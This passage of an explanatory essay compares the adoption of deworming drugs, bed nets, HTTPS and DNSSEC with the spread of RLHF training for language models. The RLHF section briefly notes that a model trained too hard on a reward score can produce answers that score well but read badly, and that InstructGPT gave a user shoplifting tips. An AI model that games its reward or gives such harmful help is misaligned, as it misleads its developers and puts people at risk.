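Learning from neighbours worked better for pineapple growers in Ghana. In a 2010 study, the economists Conley and Udry recorded whom farmers talked to about farming and how much fertiliser they used on pineapple, then a new crop for many of them. When a neighbour did surprisingly well, farmers changed their fertiliser use to be closer to his. Conley and Udry found no such pattern for a crop that farmers already knew well.

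A grower who buys fertiliser also sells the extra fruit, so a neighbour's success is a fair guide to what he would gain. He can see the result at harvest, whereas the benefits of deworming appear gradually over months and are hard to tell apart from the effects of malaria and other illnesses. The growers were also learning how much of a product to use, while the Kenyan parents were learning whether deworming was worth the trouble.

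Kremer and Miguel looked for the Ghanaian pattern in their own data. Parents who had heard of good results from their contacts were no more likely to use the drugs. Those who had heard of side effects were less likely to use them, though that result could be due to chance.

It is also easier to separate learning from similarity between friends in the Kenyan study, because it used random assignment and Conley and Udry's did not. When Kremer and Miguel ignored the random assignment and related each child's treatment to the share of other pupils at the school who took the drugs, they found a strong positive relationship, as if families were copying one another. A shared headmaster or a shared interest in health could produce the same pattern. Conley and Udry controlled for many such factors, and similarity is a less likely explanation for their result, because the farmers copied only the neighbours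 who had done surprisingly well.

### Bed nets at different prices

Bed nets give their owners a larger private benefit than deworming drugs do. They reduce overall child mortality by at least 20 percent in parts of Africa where malaria is the leading cause of death among young children. If price deterred people only because the private benefit was small, it should matter much less for nets than for deworming.

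Cohen and Dupas randomised the price of nets for pregnant women at 20 prenatal clinics in Kenya (*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, 2010). Four clinics served as a control group, and the other 16 gave nets away or charged up to 40 shillings ($0.60), which was still a 90 percent subsidy. *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) describes a second experiment, with 1,120 rural households, most of which had school-age children. Each household received a discount voucher for a new type of long-lasting net and had three months to use it at a local shop. The discounts produced 17 prices, from zero to $3.80. The table combines these results with figures from Dupas's research summary, *Subsidies for Health Products* (2013).

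| Price of a net | Pregnant women at clinics | Households with vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 99% | 98% |
| $0.60 | 39% | 73% |
| $1.50 | Not offered | about 33% |
| $3.50 | Not offered | 6% |

Demand for nets was therefore also very sensitive to price, despite their larger private benefit. The gap between the columns at $0.60 may mean that households needed time to find the money, and J-PAL suggests that the three months allowed them to save. But the two groups of buyers and the places where they bought also differed.

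Cohen and Dupas found no evidence for the claim, made by supporters of fees, that charging keeps nets from people who won't use them. In home visits after two months, about 60 percent of women were using their nets, whatever they had paid. Few women had bought at the higher prices, so the comparison is imprecise, but use among those buyers would have had to be far higher to make up for the lost sales. Women who paid more were also no more anaemic than other patients (anaemia is a common sign of malaria in pregnancy), so charging didn't direct nets to the women who needed them most.

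Cohen and Dupas also gave some buyers a surprise discount after they had agreed to pay. This separated the effect of paying from the effect of being willing to pay. Women who paid less used their nets just as much.

Bed nets can reach high coverage over several years even when the population pays most of the cost. A program in the Kilombero Valley in Tanzania began selling nets through local agents in 1996 at a 34 percent subsidy, with a further discount for vulnerable groups. *Cost-sharing strategies combining targeted public subsidies with private-sector delivery* reports that 75 percent of residents were using nets in the early 2000s. The program had no comparison area with free nets, so it doesn't show whether charging worked as well as giving nets away would have.

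### Buying again after a subsidy

Many aid workers fear that people who once got a product free will refuse to pay for it later. To test this, Dupas returned to four of the six study areas after a year and offered every household another net for $2.30. Households that had been offered the first net for $0.75 or less were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy than those that had been offered it for more. This was a 49 percent increase, which implies that about 22 percent of the first group bought the net, compared with about 15 percent of the second.

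The nets last four or five years, so most households that had received a large subsidy didn't yet need a replacement. The experiment may therefore understate how much their opinion of the nets had improved. Dupas attributes the increase to experience. The new nets were sturdier and more comfortable than older ones, and people who had slept under one could judge this for themselves.

At first, households were more likely to buy a net if more of their neighbours had received a large discount, probably because they heard about the product. A year later, households with more subsidised neighbours were less likely to buy one. Dupas suggests that the neighbours' nets had reduced malaria in the area, leaving less for another net to prevent.

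The Tanzanian figures suggest how large this effect could be. Residents of the valley had historically received an average of 1,481 infectious bites a year. After nets spread, people without a net received 349 and people with an insecticide-treated net received 105. If nets caused the whole decline, other people's nets spared someone without a net 1,132 bites a year, and having an insecticide-treated net would have spared that person only another 244. Other things may have changed since the historical measurements, so nets could have contributed less than this.

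Kenyan families had also tried the deworming drugs free for two or three years before most of them refused to pay. Dupas thinks more than 19 percent might have paid if they had not had the free trial, because it taught them that the private costs outweighed the private gains. Kremer and Miguel found no difference between families who had received two free years of treatment and those who had received three, which is some evidence against the idea that free treatment makes people feel entitled to it.

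A temporary subsidy can therefore make people more willing to pay for a product that is better than they expect, but a few users may be enough to let others know how good it is. Kremer and Miguel simulated a hypothetical product of this kind, using the actual contacts between the Kenyan schools. Subsidising one school for a single round raised total adoption by only 0.027 percent beyond the direct effect on that school. If most of a product's benefit goes to people other than the user, sustaining adoption requires a continuing subsidy.

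### Wrong beliefs

In *Keeping the Doctor Away*, Meredith, Robinson and colleagues (2013) tested whether ignorance of health risks keeps people from buying preventive products. They randomly varied prices, information and cash in Kenya, Guatemala, India and Uganda, using products such as soap, vitamins and rubber shoes that protect against worms. People who were told about the health risk learned from the information but were no more likely to buy. Peers had no effect either, although people discussed the purchase at length.

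J-PAL reports that information did not change how many people bought bed nets either, whether the message was about health or about money saved on treatment. Sleeping under a net for a year did raise demand, so beliefs evidently matter. But people may need to use a product to correct their beliefs about it, as farmers did with hybrid corn, and many preventive products have few effects that users can notice.

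### Lack of cash

Poor families may value a product but lack the cash to buy it when it is offered. The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from Meredith and colleagues, who found that giving people cash raised demand. *Determinants of household demand for bed nets in a rural area* reports that people in rural Mozambique named cost as the main reason for not owning a net. On average, they said they would pay less than three-quarters of the market price. Cohen and Dupas conclude that pregnant women in their study lacked credit or savings, because the women found the nets worth using but didn't buy them. They inferred this by elimination, since the experiment didn't vary how much cash the women had.

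A lack of cash explains the deworming results less well. The fee deterred families with iron roofs, a sign of some wealth in Busia, just as much as other families, though it should have deterred them less if cash had been the main obstacle. A lack of cash also can't explain why parents with more contacts at treated schools were less likely to take the drugs.

### Present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to immediate gains and losses. Unlike ordinary impatience, it makes people change their minds. Suppose someone counts everything after today at 70 percent of its value. If a net costs $8 and brings $10 of benefit a month later, he will refuse to buy it today because he counts the benefit as only $7. But he will agree today to buy it next month, because he discounts the price and the benefit equally when both are in the future. When next month comes, he will refuse again.

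Nearly everyone agreed to take the pills or buy a net and many then didn't, which fits this pattern, but they may have agreed only to be polite. Kremer and Miguel note a similar gap between words and actions among parents, 92 percent of whom said worms were "very bad" for children's health. Present bias also can't easily explain why more families didn't pay when the fee per child was lower. The special appeal of a price of zero, which laboratory experiments have also found, seems a better explanation.

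Dupas reports that price affects demand for malaria treatment much less than demand for prevention, especially among the poor. Shopkeepers' stocks show a similar difference. Nearly all local shops in Busia sold malaria medicine, but none of the 64 surveyed in 1999 stocked either of the program's deworming drugs. The 23 shops offered the new nets in the bed net study wouldn't pay more than $1.50 wholesale.

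Poor families evidently find money for treatment, so a lack of cash can't be the whole reason they don't buy prevention. Present bias would explain the difference, because the benefit of treatment comes soon. But even a perfectly patient person would pay more for medicine than for prevention, since someone with a fever is much more likely to need malaria medicine than a healthy person is to need a net on a given night. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

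### Benefits to others, or small benefits

Few families took deworming pills when they had to pay, and friends' experience with the pills discouraged people from taking them. Both findings would make sense if three-quarters of the benefit went to other people, or if the pills did little good for anyone. Researchers still disagree about how much the pills help. Some reviews of deworming trials have found little average effect on children's growth or school attendance, and critics have reanalysed the Kenyan data and challenged the attendance results. Kremer, Miguel and their colleagues have defended their findings and reported long-term gains in earnings.

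On either account, a parent who refused to pay may have judged the private benefit correctly. There is a strong case for giving the pills away if they mainly help other children, but not if they help hardly anyone. The fee experiment can't show which is true, because parents had the same reason to refuse in both cases.

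## Encryption of web traffic

Within about five years, browser makers, a search engine and a new nonprofit changed the price, rewards and warnings associated with web encryption, and it went from a minority of page loads to nearly all of them. Encryption spread much faster than seat belts had, but it is hard to tell what caused the growth because so much changed at once. In Kenya, by contrast, economists changed one thing at a time, usually the price. Most adopters of web encryption are organisations, which decide on behalf of the people who visit their websites.

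### What HTTPS does

A web page reaches a visitor through equipment that belongs to other people, such as a café's Wi-Fi router. HTTP, the web's original protocol, sends the page as readable text, so anyone who controls that equipment can read or change it. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) explains that HTTPS keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic and lets the browser check that it has reached the real site.

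For that check, the site needs a certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority (a company that browsers trust) confirms that the holder of a cryptographic key controls the site's name. A certificate doesn't show that the site is legitimate. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, use HTTPS.

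HTTPS protects against governments that watch or censor traffic, internet providers that insert advertisements into other people's pages, and criminals who insert malicious code. When an owner turns it on, the site's pages and visitors stay the same. Interception, unlike a house fire, often leaves no sign even when it succeeds. If someone on a café network had been reading visitors' messages, the owner would probably never have known, so he wouldn't notice when it stopped.

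### Twenty slow years

Netscape, which made an early browser, introduced HTTPS in about 1994. Online shops were among the first to use it, and the large webmail, search and social media companies followed between 2008 and 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. In 2014, about twenty years after HTTPS was introduced, Firefox still loaded fewer than 30 percent of pages over it.

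Online shops had a reason to encrypt their traffic first, since they lose sales if customers are afraid to enter a card number. Blog owners had less reason to do so, because when someone spies on their readers, the readers bear nearly all of the harm.

Certificates were also expensive. In 2015 the five largest authorities that sold them charged an average of $178 a year for a single site. Suppose interception causes a total of $1,000 of expected harm a year to a small site's owner and visitors, and the owner bears 5 percent of it. Even perfect protection would be worth only $50 a year to the owner, so he would be right not to pay $178 for a certificate, though society would gain if he did.

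Setting up a certificate could cost more than buying it. An administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the site's name, wait for the certificate authority and then configure the server. Aas and colleagues cite usability studies in which installing the certificate alone often took over an hour. Certificates also expired after a year or so, and about 20 percent of trusted ones lapsed before anyone renewed them.

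Browsers showed visitors an alarming warning if a site's certificate had expired, but nothing unusual if the site had never used encryption. Owners who adopted HTTPS therefore risked losing visitors if they made a mistake, a risk they could avoid by not adopting it.

Many owners also expected encryption to slow their sites, though with modern software the delay is negligible. CNET, a technology news site, had feared losses in speed, search traffic and advertising income. At a Google conference in 2017, it reported gains in all three after switching to HTTPS, according to a live blog by Justia. But Google was promoting HTTPS and chose the speakers, so CNET's experience may not have been typical.

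The worry about advertising was better founded. Browsers warn about or block parts of a secure page that arrive over plain HTTP, so a news site couldn't easily switch to HTTPS until its advertising suppliers did. Helme, a security researcher, thought this was probably one of the biggest obstacles for the sites that hadn't yet switched.

### How fast it spread

Firefox has the longest series of figures. The figures below come from *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues), ISRG (2019), and the trade publication SecurityWeek. ISRG is the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority.

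| Date | Firefox page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|
| 2014 | under 30% |
| December 2015 | 39% |
| June 2017 | 58% |
| Early 2020 | 81% |
| End of 2024 | over 80% |

Kerschbaumer and colleagues think the share levelled off because more people came online, including in less developed countries, where fewer page loads are encrypted. The series also understates HTTPS use throughout. With a better measure, they found that about 92 percent of page loads used HTTPS in January 2025. Most of the rest went to local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which certificates are hard to get. Excluding local addresses, the share was between 97 and 98 percent. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports similar Google figures for Chrome, which rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent in about 2020 and then levelled off.

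The share of page loads that are encrypted is a poor measure of whether the typical site owner adopted HTTPS, because a few huge sites account for so many of the loads. In February 2017, when most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, only 40 percent of the million most popular sites supported it, and 10 percent sent visitors to the encrypted version automatically. Browsing habits also affect the share. Felt and colleagues describe two people who read the same nine unencrypted search results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10 percent of her page loads are encrypted. The other returns to Google's encrypted results page after each one, so about 50 percent of his are.

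### What changed for site owners

Six changes between 2013 and 2026 made encryption more attractive to site owners or harder for them to avoid.

| Change | Date | Main effect on the owner's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance disclosures | 2013 | Made the harm more believable |
| Google's ranking signal | 2014 | Added a small joint benefit |
| HTTP/2 only over encryption | 2015 | Added a joint benefit |
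| Let's Encrypt | December 2015 | Cut the cost |
| "Not secure" labels | 2017–2018 | Made the lack of protection visible |
| Chrome's secure default | Planned for 2026 | Nearly removes the choice |

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet traffic on a vast scale. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes an "encryption rush" across the industry. Google encrypted the links between its data centres, and the body that sets internet standards declared pervasive monitoring an attack.

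Encryption kept growing after the disclosures, whereas demand for flood insurance fades after a flood. One likely reason is that lapses in encryption are visible, since a company that lets a certificate expire hears from its visitors the same day.

In August 2014 Google announced that its search engine would rank encrypted sites slightly higher. Site owners care a great deal about search rank, so even a slight boost could matter to them. But because rank is relative, the first site in a field to encrypt could move ahead of its rivals, while once they had all encrypted, the boost would only keep each site from falling behind the others. MarTech's *Moving To HTTPS Can Backfire* pointed out that month that some of the components sites relied on, including some of Google's own products, weren't ready for encryption.

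HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, became a standard in May 2015. It can send many files over one connection at once. The standard allows unencrypted use, but the makers of the main browsers decided to support HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. Site owners who had put off HTTPS because they feared it would slow their sites now needed it to get the speed gains of HTTP/2.

Some benefits of encryption came without anyone arranging them. YouTube found that HTTPS nearly eliminated many kinds of streaming error, because network equipment could no longer alter the video in transit. Other benefits existed only because Google chose to rank encrypted sites higher and browser makers chose to support HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. These companies could add benefits to a preventive innovation because site owners needed them to reach an audience. Few promoters of prevention have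 that kind of power, and a health ministry, for example, can't make bed nets more comfortable just by requiring it.

Browser makers also limited other new features to HTTPS sites, such as one that lets a page work offline. Felt and colleagues think large sites adopted HTTPS partly to use such features.

### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December 2015. Its founders came from the University of Michigan, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla. To get a certificate, a site's owner runs a program on the server that requests one from Let's Encrypt. In the usual method, Let's Encrypt replies with a test, such as putting a particular file on the site. It then checks over the web that the file is there, which shows that the requester controls the site, and issues the certificate. The program can renew the certificate automatically before it expires.

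Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people would want to renew by hand four times a year. Automatic renewal spares site owners a repeated decision, as longer flood insurance policies would. Among the million most popular sites in early 2019, 2.2 percent of those using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9 percent of all HTTPS sites, popular or not.

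A low price alone had not been enough. StartCom, another certificate authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011 but charged to cancel them. This became a problem in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their certificates. Aas and colleagues attribute their own success to certificates that were both free and automatic, and argue that each feature depended on the other, because nobody could afford to issue millions of free certificates by hand. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for 223 million names.

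Many owners of those names never made a decision about encryption. In September 2016 three companies, Shopify, OVH and the firm behind WordPress.com, hosted 47 percent of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates, and all three had announced they would get certificates for their customers. Rogers expected adoption to be fastest when a few people in authority decide, as hosting companies could on the web.

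Some site owners obtained certificates but didn't use them, just as early drivers had seat belts they didn't wear. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54 percent of domains used the certificates they had obtained. Aertsen and colleagues tested 25,000 domain names later that year and found that 63 percent were using their certificates, while another 11 percent had a certificate from a different authority.

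### Labels and defaults

For years, browsers marked encrypted sites with a padlock and left other sites unmarked. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page, and in July 2018 Chrome began labelling every HTTP site "Not secure". Like crash ratings, the labels showed people a difference in protection they couldn't otherwise see. They also shifted some of the burden of insecurity from visitors to site owners, who might lose worried visitors.

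It is less clear how many visitors left. Search Engine Land's *Nearly half of users have a bad reaction to ‘not secure’ browser* reports that a marketing agency surveyed 1,324 people in Britain, of whom 47 percent knew roughly what the warning meant. People may act differently when they want to read a page than they say they would in a survey. But the label could influence site owners even if visitors ignored it, because a company may not want the words "not secure" beside its name.

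Visitors don't see a label for every unencrypted connection. Many sites still use HTTP for an instant before redirecting to the secure version, too briefly for the label to be seen, but an attacker can exploit that instant. When Google contacted the companies responsible for most of the remaining HTTP traffic, it found that switching wasn't especially hard for many of them, but they had given it no attention.

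Browsers also let users refuse unencrypted pages, but few users do. About two million people have ever turned on Firefox's strict mode, which warns them before loading a page over HTTP, and about a third of them later turned it off. By comparison, Mozilla's 2025 study alone had data from over 140 million users.

Google therefore announced in October 2025 that Chrome would, by default, ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. It planned to make the change in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who use Chrome's enhanced protection, and in October 2026 for everyone else. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Users can still click through the warning or disable it, but it would give site owners who depend on new visitors a strong reason to adopt HTTPS.

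Google could make this change only because nearly every site had already switched. In 2015 the same default would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and people would probably have learned to ignore the warning or changed browsers. The White House made HTTPS mandatory for US federal agencies' sites earlier, in 2015.

### Which changes mattered?

Nobody has separated the effects of these changes. Most of them applied to the whole web at once, so there was no comparison group like the American states that had not yet passed a belt law. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list the likely causes of the growth between 2016 and 2019 but do not determine which combination was responsible. The evidence for the disclosures, the ranking signal, HTTP/2 and the labels is mainly timing, along with companies' stated reasons.

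When encryption is already spreading, the timing of an increase is weak evidence of its cause. In the first half of August 2016, the encrypted share of top Google results rose from 33.9 to 35.6 percent on one tracking service. Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Google Boosts HTTPS Ranking Signal* (2016) reports that Google had not strengthened its ranking signal for encrypted sites, although the rise made it look that way.

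In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) came closest to testing separate causes by comparing sites at a single date. They scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 and found that 60 percent of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45 percent of the rest. They then looked for features associated with adoption using mutual information, which in their analysis runs from 0, when two features are unrelated, to 1, when one fully determines the other.

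Newer sites were hardly more likely to use HTTPS than older ones. In the largest sample of less popular sites, the link between age and encryption had a score of 0.003. The score was just as low for the link between encryption and having server software that worked with Let's Encrypt's simplest installation program. Making set-up easier for administrators therefore seems to have done little by itself to spread HTTPS, at least by 2017.

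The choice of hosting company mattered more. Among the less popular sites, 81 percent of those on Cloudflare had HTTPS, compared with 24 percent on GoDaddy and 25 percent of those that ran their own servers. Cloudflare turned encryption on automatically at no charge, while GoDaddy charged for it on most of its plans. Mirian and colleagues conclude that cost and automatic support are associated with adoption.

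OVH is an exception in their figures. It also turned HTTPS on automatically and free of charge, yet only 49 percent of its less popular sites had it, barely more than the average. The automatic setting applied to new sites, so older customers may not have switched. Cloudflare also sells protection from attacks, and its customers may care more about security to begin with.

The evidence on price has a similar weakness. Of the less popular sites that changed certificate authority, 29 percent moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8 percent of the top sites. This shows that less popular sites like to save money on certificates. But a site that already had a certificate was probably encrypted before it moved, so these moves can't show how many owners had gone without encryption because of the price.

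Let's Encrypt probably contributed much more to the number of encrypted sites than to the share of browsing that was encrypted. Most sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS, yet in September 2019 its certificates secured only 3.7 percent of new encrypted connections made by Firefox beta users. Connections aren't the same as page loads, but the share of page loads over HTTPS had risen by about 40 percentage points since Let's Encrypt opened, and its certificates can't have directly accounted for most of that rise. ISRG calls Let's Encrypt's role "pivotal", which seems fair for small sites. Large sites could already afford certificates, so the other changes must explain more of their adoption of HTTPS.

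Countries also differed in ways that these changes don't explain. In February 2017 the typical Firefox user in Japan loaded 37 percent of pages over HTTPS, compared with 67 percent in the United States, though both countries had the same browsers and free certificates. Felt and colleagues could only suggest reasons, such as old equipment or less concern about privacy. By January 2025 Japan's share had reached 94 percent, but the share across ten of the world's least developed countries was still only 72 percent.

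### DNSSEC

DNSSEC, another preventive innovation for the web, had far fewer of these aids. When someone types a site's name, the browser asks a computer called a resolver, usually run by the internet provider, for the numerical address of the site's server. The resolver looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS). An attacker who forges the reply can send the visitor to the wrong server. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the replies so that the resolver can detect forgeries. It works only if the site's owner signs the name and the resolver checks the signature, so neither gains much by acting alone.

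Engineers finalized the current version of DNSSEC in 2005, and the top level of the domain name system has had signatures since 2010. In the mid-2020s, resolvers checked signatures for roughly a third of the world's internet users, according to measurements by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Only about 4 or 5 percent of .com names had signatures.

Browsers don't label sites that lack DNSSEC, and no search engine ranks sites higher for having it. Signing a domain name doesn't make the site faster either. A mistake can make the site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, as happened to some users of the messaging service Slack in 2021 after a failed attempt to introduce DNSSEC. Most owners would therefore be taking a small but visible risk for a benefit they can't see.

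Many security engineers doubt that DNSSEC is worth having, so it may not need labels and rewards like those for HTTPS. Thomas Ptacek argued in *Against DNSSEC* (2015) that it is expensive to deploy and adds little to the protection sites already get from encryption. If a forged reply sends a visitor to an impostor's server, the impostor normally lacks a valid certificate for the site's name, and the browser gives a warning. DNSSEC therefore had less left to prevent as HTTPS spread.

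Defenders of DNSSEC reply that certificates depend on the domain name system. Let's Encrypt looks up a site's address to check who controls it, so an attacker who can forge the response could obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site. Aas and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they had not solved this. They were experimenting with checking from several places on the internet at once, which makes forgery harder without requiring site owners to do anything. DNSSEC would stop forged responses, but not an attacker who diverts the traffic between Let's Encrypt and the site.

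Adoption figures can't settle this dispute. In the Netherlands and Sweden, where the national registries gave discounts for signed domain names, roughly half or more of all names are signed. The discounts show that a joint benefit can spread DNSSEC too, but the companies that sell names would have had the same reason to claim them even if the signatures prevented no attacks.

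## Training on human feedback, an alignment method that improved the product

Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because they worried that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals, but it also made language models, the systems behind chatbots, much more useful. That usefulness was itself a reward for adopting RLHF, whereas Google and the browser makers had to add some of the rewards for encrypting a website.

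### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At that stage it can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with a list of similar questions. So developers usually train it next on example answers, a stage that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then takes three steps.

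1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
2. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model's scores translate into predictions about people's choices:

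chance that people prefer A to B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score any number of answers without anyone reading them, which makes the method affordable.

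But a score is only an estimate of what people would like, and a language model trained too hard on it may produce answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point:

objective = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, set β at 0.02 in its first major use of the method. At that setting, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.09 points.

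### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers had previously tried to make AI systems learn goals from people's comparisons, but only on simple problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach work on much harder ones. They pointed out that nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly, and that a simple formula may reward behaviour nobody wanted. They connected this difficulty to wider concerns about misaligned AI.

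In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although people had judged less than 1 percent of what it did.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The team used about 13,000 requests for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final step. They called the result InstructGPT.

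The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In 85 percent of comparisons, they preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The raters were a small paid group who agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Many of the test requests came from people using an earlier InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar for requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and for raters who had supplied no training data.

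### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the lost performance, extra development expense or delay in release that a developer accepts by using an alignment method. Jan Leike, who worked on both papers, separates these three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines lost performance as a model's test score before safety training minus its score afterwards.

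InstructGPT had such a tax. The table gives scores for the largest models when the request included a few worked examples. The tests use different scales, but a higher score is always better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
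| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The fix was to keep training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data during RLHF. This recovered all of the lost performance on two of the tests and about three-quarters of it on the other two, and made little difference to the raters' preferences. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting point didn't work nearly as well. In a small model, even 100 times the usual penalty failed to restore the scores.

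The fix worked less well when requests came without worked examples, which is how most people use a chatbot. On such requests, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the fix raised it only to 15.2.

The development tax was small. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day of computing at a million billion calculations a second). The supervised stage took 4.9 and RLHF with the fix took 60, together less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. The fix roughly doubled the time needed for the RLHF stage, so OpenAI accepted a slightly higher development tax in return for a lower performance tax.

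Later research has continued to find losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also cites an experiment on a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The model lost more of its general ability as training made it safer. Models also give less diverse answers after RLHF, according to *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026).

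The 2025 survey defines the tax as an inevitable sacrifice. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 review, finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. That seems right, because InstructGPT with the fix beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

### How the method spread and changed

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which other companies build its models into their products (OpenAI, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). According to OpenAI, this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The change came four and a half years after the 2017 paper.

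Four large developers had used RLHF within eighteen months of InstructGPT's release. Anthropic published its own results with the method in April 2022, and DeepMind described Sparrow, a research chatbot trained in a similar way, that September. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Meta used RLHF for the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls RLHF a "default ingredient" in many developers' training.

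Three of these four developers had a head start. OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper together, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote it, later helped found Anthropic. Only Meta adopted the method as an outsider. Companies also choose how much to disclose about their training, so nobody can draw an adoption curve for RLHF like the one for hybrid corn.

Developers have since changed much of the 2022 method. Direct preference optimisation (2023) trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (2024) needs only a judgement of whether each answer is desirable, instead of comparisons (*InstructionCP* (2024) summarises both). In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model replaces some of the human raters and judges answers by written principles. *From Tokens To Agents* reports that developers also use far more example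 answers, often millions, and generate many of them with other models.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists two further additions that are now common at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check sets the reward, for example by testing whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The other is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Developers kept the general idea and replaced many of the details, as surgeons did with Lister's antisepsis.

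### Why developers adopted it quickly

RLHF does well on most of Rogers's five attributes. Its relative advantage was large and immediate, because raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one with over 100 times as many parameters. It was also compatible with developers' existing practice, since they could add it to a finished model without changing how they built the model.

Developers could also try it on a small model first. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reports that OpenAI tested InstructGPT with selected customers before making it the default. Observability was even better, because anyone could type the same request into both models and compare the answers. If InstructGPT has an 85 percent chance of winning each comparison, someone who makes ten comparisons has a 99 percent chance of seeing it win most of them. Testing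 protection against a rare harm takes longer.

Complexity is the exception. The developer has to run several models at once, and in OpenAI's experiments, training broke down if the adjustments were too large. Developers put up with these difficulties, as surgeons did with those of ether.

This explanation has the same weakness as the scores for anaesthesia and antisepsis, because it comes from people who already know that the method spread. ChatGPT's popularity would also have pushed rivals to copy whatever OpenAI had done. But ChatGPT was popular partly because it followed instructions, so the two explanations overlap.

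RLHF improved the product as well as alignment, and the better product more than covered the cost, so even a developer who saw no danger in AI had reason to use it.

### What the cheap methods have in common

Wide adoption of RLHF has made chatbots better behaved. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, report that early language models refused almost no harmful requests, while current ones refuse more than 97 percent. They credit such improvements with helping AI spread around the world. RLHF accounts for only part of the change, since developers also use filters and other safety training. InstructGPT itself, which OpenAI had trained to put helpfulness first, gave shoplifting tips to a user who asked for them.

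It is less clear how much protection RLHF gives against catastrophic failures. Dung and Mai consider this in terms of defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Suppose a developer uses ten safeguards, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they all fail under the same conditions.

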